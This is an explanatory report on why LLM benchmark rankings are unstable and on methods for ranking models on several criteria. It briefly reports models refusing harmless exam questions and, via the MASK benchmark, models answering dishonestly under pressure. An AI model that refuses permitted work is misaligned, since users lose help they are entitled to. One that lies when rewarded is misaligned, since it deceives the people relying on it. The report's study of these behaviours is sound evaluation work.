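The study's models had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and came from older families, such as OPT, Pythia and Llama 3, so the results may not apply to the current leading models. The small task sets also inflate the average shift. A model that gets half of 60 items right has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, enough to move it several places among close competitors.

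Model rankings can change even within one kind of task. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a German public-sector benchmark, tested 39 models on German summarization using four sets of documents. Mistral Small 3.1 ranked first on two of the sets but 27th on a set of Swiss court decisions. Llama 3.3 70B ranked between second and fourth on three sets but 24th on the Swiss decisions.

Mistral Small 3.1 ranked fourth overall and Llama 3.3 70B sixth, but both came in the bottom half on Swiss court decisions, so a court that relied on the overall ranking could have chosen a model that did poorly on court decisions. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the Swiss set is one of the larger ones. Both models did well on the other documents, which suggests that the Swiss decisions or their reference summaries require something different. Model rankings were similar across most pairs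 of document sets, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.83, but the correlation between the Swiss decisions and a set of German ministry publications was only 0.46.

The length of the background text can also change a model's rank. Qwen3 4B ranked first on a set of German questions that each came with a few hundred words of background. It ranked 20th on a set of legal questions with about 5,500 words of background, where it often failed to find the right information.

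Dalerci and colleagues also asked whether an agency could rely on public datasets instead of building its own test. The ranking from public data alone correlated with the full ranking at 0.91 for summarization and 0.88 for question answering. These figures overstate the agreement, because the full ranking includes the public data. Even so, the two rankings shared only seven of their top ten models for summarization and six for question answering.

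Small differences between the models contributed to this instability. In the full ranking, only 18% of pairs of neighboring models were statistically distinguishable for summarization and 5% for question answering. Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading the results as broad tiers. An agency could use public rankings to rule out the weaker models, then test the remaining few on its own documents.

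### People using the models

A benchmark usually gives a model all the information it needs in a clear question, but people may leave out something important or misunderstand the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of these problems in a randomized study of 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, then had to identify possible conditions and decide what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to the hospital. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search.

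| | Chatbots alone | People using the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that participants often didn't know what information the chatbot needed, and that its replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, so people had trouble telling which to follow.

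The same chatbots did far worse with users than without them, which is strong evidence that scores measured without users can overstate performance with them. The evidence about rankings is weak because three models can be ranked in only six ways, so even a perfect match or a complete reversal could easily be chance. The chatbots are also from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. A better score on a medical exam wouldn't show that, because an exam doesn't require the model to ask for anything.

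Similarly, code that passes tests may not be useful. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 on an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to attempt 18 tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but all the passing code that METR reviewed needed more work before it could be used. Common problems included missing documentation and poor code quality. In a 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified, METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests.

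The first METR study tested only one agent, so it can't show whether a ranking would change. The second suggests that it might. If two agents pass the same number of tests but one writes tidier code, maintainers will accept more of its work.

### Honesty and other conduct

A model's rank on capability is a particularly uncertain guide to its conduct, such as whether it is honest or refuses harmful requests. Some tests of conduct make the link look stronger than it is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues calculated a general factor from ordinary capability benchmarks and found that many safety benchmark scores rose closely with it. A developer could therefore present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. More recently, BBQ, a test of social bias, was found to rank models much as reasoning tests do, which suggests that the problem persists.

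The MASK benchmark, which Ren, Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures accuracy and honesty separately. A model first answers a question without pressure, then responds in a situation that rewards a different answer, such as speaking for a company with something to hide. Accuracy is how often the first answer is true. A model is dishonest if its second answer contradicts its first, whether or not the first was true. Larger models were generally more accurate but not more honest.

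Many earlier tests of "truthfulness" measured knowledge and honesty together. A model that knows more facts will make fewer false statements on such a test even if it is just as willing to lie as other models, so its higher rank is evidence of knowledge rather than honesty.

A model's behavior can also affect a score meant to measure its ability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, only Anthropic's models refused any of the harmless questions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries. This lowered its consistency from 67.4% to 63.0%, because one failure can make a whole family of questions count as failed. Kelly and colleagues found that counting every refusal, cut-off answer and technical error as correct would swap only three pairs of neighboring models in the ranking.

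## Comparing models on several criteria

A buyer may want a model that is accurate, fast and honest, but find that a different model leads on each criterion. Researchers usually leave readers to combine these results themselves. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher et al., 2025) found that 88% of papers on text generation in 2024 reported several metrics separately, while only 7.6% compared methods on all of them jointly.

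### Dominance and the Pareto front

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, use three models' results on Formal Logic, one of the 57 subjects in MMLU, as recorded by HELM:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length of answer (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, less time and shorter answers are better. The exact model versions are GPT-4-1106-Preview, Qwen1.5-14B and GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613. They date from 2023 and early 2024 and are far behind current models, so the table only illustrates the method.

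One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of models that no other model dominates. All three models here are on the front, because each leads on one criterion.

Without the length column, Qwen1.5 dominates GPT-3.5 because it is more accurate and faster, which leaves only GPT-4 and Qwen1.5 on the Pareto front. Length is a weak reason to keep GPT-3.5, because the questions are multiple-choice and a one-letter answer takes one byte. Qwen1.5's second byte is probably just a space or a period.

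Unless models tie exactly, an extra criterion can add models to the Pareto front but can't remove any. If 20 models' scores on each criterion are unrelated to their scores on the others, the front contains an average of 3.6 models with two criteria, 7.3 with three and 14.2 with five. The front is smaller when models that score well on one criterion tend to score well on the others, and larger when the criteria conflict. An evaluator who adds every available metric may therefore be unable to rule out any model.

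### The price in a weighted average

The most common way to get a single ranking is a weighted average. For accuracy and time, it amounts to

score = accuracy − c × seconds

where c is the price of a second in units of accuracy. GPT-4 is 0.16 more accurate than Qwen1.5 and takes 0.17 seconds longer, so it wins if 0.16 is more than 0.17c, which means that c is below about 0.94. At that price, a user would give up 9.4 percentage points of accuracy to save a tenth of a second.

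| Price of a second (c) | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.94 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.94 to 3.1 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| Above 3.1 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |

Every weighted average implies a value of c, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Even with equal weights, the winner can depend on the unit of time. With time in seconds, equal weights set c to 1, and Qwen1.5 narrowly wins by 0.17 to 0.16. With time in minutes, they set c to 1/60, and GPT-4 wins easily.

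Evaluators often try to avoid this problem by rescaling each criterion so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. How much a given difference in one criterion counts against another then depends on which models are in the table. With equal weights on rescaled accuracy and time, Qwen1.5 scores 0.68, GPT-4 0.50 and GPT-3.5 0.24. If GPT-3.5 is removed, GPT-4 and Qwen1.5 tie at 0.50. GPT-3.5 could not have ranked first, but its low accuracy widened the accuracy range and so reduced GPT-4's rescaled accuracy lead over Qwen1.5.

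A weighted average may also never rank first a model that is the right choice for someone. Suppose a fourth model has an accuracy of 0.55 and takes 0.42 seconds. It is on the front, but it scores higher than GPT-4 only if c is above 1.43 and higher than Qwen1.5 only if c is below 0.6, so no value of c ranks it first. But it is the only model that a company could use if it needs an accuracy of at least 0.5 within 0.45 seconds.

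Averaging assumes that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) questions this assumption. A quick reply, for example, doesn't make up for a wrong drug dose. One alternative is to rank each model by its score on its worst criterion, but this also requires a common scale, because without one we can't tell which criterion is the worst.

Some criteria have an order but no unit. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, mention the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. A high risk is worse than a limited one, but the scale doesn't define how much worse, so any average that includes these levels depends on arbitrary numbers assigned to them.

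### Majority cycles

Counting wins avoids the problem of units. Take the models two at a time, and let the one that is better on more criteria win. On Formal Logic:

- GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length.
- Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time.
- GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

Every model loses to one of the others, so the majority results don't form a ranking. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in elections in 1785.

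Counting majorities also leaves out the size of each lead. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its answers are 0.17 bytes shorter, although GPT-4 answers 25 more questions per hundred correctly.

Gordienko and colleagues suggest giving an important criterion more than one vote, but that doesn't help much here. If accuracy has two votes, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tie at two votes each. If it has three, it outvotes time and length together, and the result is the accuracy ranking. Evaluators can also give a criterion extra votes by accident. HELM records four versions of accuracy, which differ in how strictly an answer must match the key, so a majority vote that includes them all gives accuracy four votes.

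Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. This shows that cycles can arise in almost any subject, but not that they are common within one. The search covered every combination of three metrics from a list of six and three models from a list of 22, about 30,800 combinations per subject, and a subject counted if it had a single cycle. Even if three metrics ranked three models at random, the rankings would form a cycle only one time in 18.

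A second analysis better shows how often an evaluator would encounter a cycle. It compared 83 sets of three to nine models on accuracy, time and length in each subject, a total of 4,731 cases. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 81% of cases. One model beat every other in 84% of cases, including all those with a consistent ranking, which is enough for someone who only needs to choose one model.

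### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings has some defect of this kind. In benchmark terms, each criterion ranks the models, and a rule turns those rankings into an overall one. With at least three models and two criteria, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. The overall ranking is consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
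3. A model that is ahead of another on every criterion is also ahead overall.
4. The overall order of two models depends only on how each criterion orders those two, and not on which other models are in the table.
5. No single criterion always decides the overall order.

Majority voting violates the condition of consistency, as the cycle on Formal Logic shows. Ranking by accuracy alone meets every condition except the last.

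Under the theorem, any rule that meets the other conditions fails on some combination of rankings, though not necessarily on every table. The theorem covers only rules that use the order of the models and ignore the gaps between their scores. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, call benchmarks with such rules *ordinal* and those that average scores *cardinal*. A weighted average of the original scores isn't subject to the theorem, but it needs weights that someone can defend.

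### Average ranks

Many leaderboards rank models by their average rank across criteria or tasks, or by their average win rate against other models, which gives the same order. This always produces a consistent ranking, but it violates the condition that the order of two models shouldn't depend on which other models are included.

On Formal Logic, all three models have an average rank of 2. Now add an invented model that Qwen1.5 dominates, with an accuracy of 0.45, a time of 0.35 seconds and a length of 2.5 bytes:

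| Model | Rank on accuracy | Rank on time | Rank on length | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2.33 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Added model | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.00 |

Qwen1.5 now ranks first, although none of the original results changed and nobody has a reason to prefer the added model to Qwen1.5. A developer could use this to raise its own model's rank by submitting a slightly worse copy of that model.

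Real results on High School World History show a similar effect. Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and Claude 3 Opus came third. When they added Llama-2-13B, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5-72B and GPT-3.5. Llama-2-13B was less accurate than all 15 models, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Adding it therefore moved Claude 3 Opus down one place on time but didn't change GPT-3.5's place.

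Adding a model reversed the order of at least one pair of models in 44 of the 57 subjects. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and one reversal between neighbors in the middle of the ranking is enough for a subject to count. The World History case is more serious because it affected models near the top.

### Single-peaked rankings

Gordienko and colleagues argue that Arrow's first condition is too strong. Real criteria follow patterns, so a rule for benchmarks need not handle every conceivable combination of rankings.

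The rankings are *single-peaked* if the models can be arranged in a line so that each criterion has one best point and results get steadily worse on either side of it. If the line runs from small models to large ones, for example, speed may be best at the small end and accuracy at the large end or somewhere in between. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when rankings are single-peaked, majority voting among the criteria gives a consistent ranking if the number of criteria is odd. Majority voting then also meets Arrow's last three conditions.

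With three models, the rankings are single-peaked if at least one model is never last, because that model can go in the middle of the line. On Formal Logic, each model is last on one criterion. On another MMLU subject, Human Aging, GPT-4-0613 is never last:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
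| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

GPT-4-0613 ranks first because it beats each of the other two models on two of the three criteria. GPT-3.5 is second, and GPT-4-1106-Preview is last, although it is the most accurate of the three. This ranking is consistent but not necessarily useful, because both of GPT-4-0613's wins depend on the length criterion, where it leads by only 0.013 and 0.027 bytes.

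How often rankings are single-peaked depends heavily on the criteria. These are the percentages of cases across the 83 sets of models and 57 subjects:

| Criteria | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three versions of accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two versions of accuracy, and time or length | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| One version of accuracy, time and length | 39.8% | 80.8% |

The last column is higher because majorities can be consistent even when the rankings aren't single-peaked. Single-peaked rankings are most common when the metrics are similar, such as three versions of accuracy, but they are least needed there because similar metrics seldom disagree. Single-peaked rankings also become rarer as the number of models grows. With three metrics, 93% of cases were single-peaked for sets of three models, but only 23% for a set of nine.

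Results were less favorable on 80 datasets from OpenML, a platform for sharing machine-learning experiments. When the researchers compared seven classifiers on accuracy, training time and prediction time, none of the datasets had single-peaked rankings. Majority voting still gave a consistent ranking on 40 datasets, and on 21 others one classifier beat all the rest.

If no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend taking the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it. This produced a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19 datasets. On Formal Logic, the group contains all three models, so users have to choose based on their own priorities.

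Even a consistent ranking depends partly on which questions are in the test. When Gordienko and colleagues resampled the questions in the MMLU cases that had a consistent ranking, the same model ranked first in 87% of samples on average, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 76%.

### Diversity against stability

A benchmark with many different tasks covers more of what users need, but its overall ranking depends more on how much each task counts. Zhang and Hardt measured this in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks. Their measure of diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and close to 1 if the tasks' rankings are unrelated.

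To test the stability of averages, Zhang and Hardt calculated what would happen if random answers replaced some of the correct answers in a task. In expectation, this leaves the models in the same order on the task but shrinks the gaps between them. If half the answers are random, a lead of 10 points becomes 5. The task therefore counts for less in the average, as if it had a lower weight. They searched for the mixture of noise across tasks that would change the overall ranking most.

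On SuperGLUE, a set of eight fairly similar language tasks, diversity was 0.13 and the worst mixture reversed the order of 12% of model pairs. On OpenLLM, whose six tasks range from common sense to mathematics, diversity was 0.82 and the worst mixture reversed 54%. The correlation between diversity and this kind of instability was 0.96. For benchmarks that combine ranks, which were tested by adding weaker models, the correlation was 0.61.

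These are worst cases, because the search could make up to about 99% of a task's answers random, which would let one task count a hundred times as much as another. When at least half of the answers had to stay correct, so that the weights differed by no more than a factor of two, 13% of pairs on OpenLLM still changed order. That is a more realistic estimate of how much an evaluator's choice of weights could affect the ranking.

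If every task ranks the models identically, no change of weights can reorder them, so that end of the trade-off is certain. The rest has been observed in existing benchmarks but not proven, unlike the conflict between accuracy and realism in restored images. Still, the designer of a diverse benchmark should expect users to disagree with any single overall ranking, and should publish the results for each task.

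### Partial rankings

An evaluator can also decline to rank models when the evidence conflicts. *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (Mesinga Mwafise, 2026) surveys methods based on *partial orders*, which rank some pairs and leave others incomparable. On accuracy and time, Qwen1.5 ranks above GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 is incomparable with both. Three full rankings fit this partial one, with GPT-4 in first, second or third place. Varying how much accuracy a second is worth produces the same three rankings. If length is also a criterion, no pair is comparable, and all six possible rankings fit.

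*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) uses this approach to compare three methods of training neural networks on eight problems. The criteria were the lowest error a method reached in a fixed time and the time it took to reach a given error. Rodemann and Blocher kept a separate partial ranking for each problem and calculated how typical each ranking was. The least typical ranking came from a network trained on the text of *War and Peace*, where the simplest method beat the other two, which are refinements of it. Averaging over the eight problems would have hidden this exception.

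### Generalized stochastic dominance

A partial ranking based on the Pareto front can leave too many pairs of models unranked, because it uses little of the information in the scores. *Generalized stochastic dominance* (GSD) uses more of it without specifying how much gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another.

Let Φ(A) be model A's results on a randomly chosen dataset, with one entry for each criterion. A *utility function* u turns these results into a single number that represents how much they are worth to a user. GSD considers every utility function that meets two requirements:

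- Results that are at least as good on every criterion are worth at least as much.
- An improvement that is at least as large on every criterion is worth at least as much. (For criteria without units, the rule compares the levels at which the improvement starts and ends.)

Model A dominates model B if

E[u(Φ(A))] ≥ E[u(Φ(B))] for every such u

In other words, A is at least as good on average for every user whose preferences meet the two requirements, however much they care about each criterion. The *GSD-front* is the set of models that no other model strictly dominates in this sense. Jansen and colleagues proved that it is never larger than the Pareto front.

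It can be smaller, as in their example of two classifiers on four datasets. The entries are accuracy and speed.

| Dataset | Classifier X | Classifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75, slow | 0.99, slow |
| 2 | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast |
| 3 | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast |
| 4 | 0.96, slow | 0.75, slow |

Classifiers X and Y are each better on two of the four datasets, so both are on the Pareto front. But if a user is equally likely to encounter any of the four, X and Y give the same mix of results, except that Y's best slow result is 0.99 and X's is 0.96. Y is therefore at least as good for everyone, and only Y is on the GSD-front.

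GSD doesn't settle real conflicts between criteria. On Formal Logic, it leaves all three models unranked because some users care almost entirely about accuracy and others almost entirely about time or length. An advantage of GSD over average ranks is that its comparison of two models never depends on a third.

Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, applied the method to eight classifiers on 16 datasets, using accuracy, the Brier score and a measure of discrimination as criteria. In this sample, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, dominated the other seven. But its advantage over a random forest and an ordinary linear model was not statistically significant, so the data supported a leading group of three rather than one winner. A single decision tree was significantly worse than every other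 method.

Being on the front means only that no alternative dominates. Garces Arias and colleagues compared human writing with text that a small language model produced by five different methods. They used one automatic metric and ratings from two of the researchers, who didn't know the source of each text. Human writing had the highest average on the metric and from both raters. But the test was designed to show only that none of the five methods dominated human writing, and they warn against reading the result as proof that human text is superior. The result would also lose its statistical significance if more than one of the 50 prompts were unrepresentative.

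### The buyer still has to choose

One objection to partial rankings is that a company usually needs a single model. If it gets a list of undominated models, it still has to choose among them, which is the hardest part of the decision. A long list may also give the false impression that all the models on it are about equally good.

The evaluator can't choose a model alone, however, because the choice depends on how much accuracy a second is worth to the buyer. GPT-4 is right for a company that values a second at 0.1 of accuracy, and Qwen1.5 is right for one that values it at 2. A single ranking would mislead one of them. The evaluator can instead report the value at which the choice changes, so that each company needs to decide only whether its own value is above or below 0.94. A Murphy diagram does the same for users of forecasts who have different thresholds for acting.

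The objection is stronger for people who don't have the time or knowledge to decide how much one criterion should count against another. They need default weights, which an evaluator can offer as long as they are stated in units that users can judge, such as points of accuracy per second. A website could also let people enter their own weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) analyzes benchmarks of this kind, in which each model has a profile of scores and users request comparisons under the weights they choose.

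### A procedure for evaluators

Suppose a company runs an online course and wants one of the three models to answer students' multiple-choice logic questions. The costs below are invented.

1. Name the use. The evaluator should write down who will use the model, what they will ask and what happens to the answers. Here, students read the answer immediately, and a tutor corrects it later if it is wrong. A different use, such as sorting questions overnight, would make speed much less important.

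2. Derive the criteria from the costs of errors and delays. Suppose a wrong answer takes up 50 cents of a tutor's time and each second of waiting costs the company 1 cent, because some students give up. A second is then worth 0.01/0.50 = 0.02 of accuracy. An extra byte costs nothing, so length isn't a criterion. If some mistakes did more harm than others, the evaluator would count them separately instead of using overall accuracy.

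3. Set minimum requirements. These are for weaknesses that no strength can make up for. If the company must run the model on its own computers, only Qwen1.5 qualifies, because its weights are public. The evaluator should apply such requirements before looking for dominated models. Qwen1.5 dominates GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, but if a legal restriction ruled out Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 would be a candidate again. Requirements also need a margin for error. Formal Logic has 126 questions, so GPT-4's accuracy of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.04, and the test can't guarantee that its true accuracy is above 0.6.

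4. Remove the dominated models. If all three models meet the requirements, GPT-3.5 drops out here. The evidence against it isn't conclusive, since Qwen1.5's lead in accuracy is 0.09 with a standard error of about 0.06 (treating the two scores as separate samples). Dropping it is still reasonable for a company that will buy only one model, but a published report should say that Qwen1.5 probably dominates it.

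5. Report the weights under which each remaining model wins, with their uncertainty. The best estimate is that GPT-4 wins if a second is worth less than 0.94 of accuracy and Qwen1.5 wins if it is worth more. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in accuracy runs from about 0.04 to 0.28, which puts the break-even price anywhere from 0.23 to 1.65. Times vary as well, and a change of 5% in each model's time could move the best estimate to between 0.76 and 1.24. The company's price of 0.02 is far below all these figures, so it should choose GPT-4. A company with a price of 1 would need a longer test.

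6. Claim only what the validity evidence supports. These results support the claim that GPT-4 is the best of the three on questions like those in Formal Logic, for users who put a low price on time. They don't show that it is the best at logical reasoning in general or the best tutor. Benchmark rankings predict results on closely related tests much better than they predict results with real users, and the times HELM recorded may not match those on the company's own connection. Before signing a contract, the company should try both GPT-4 and Qwen1.5 on its own questions, with some of its own students.
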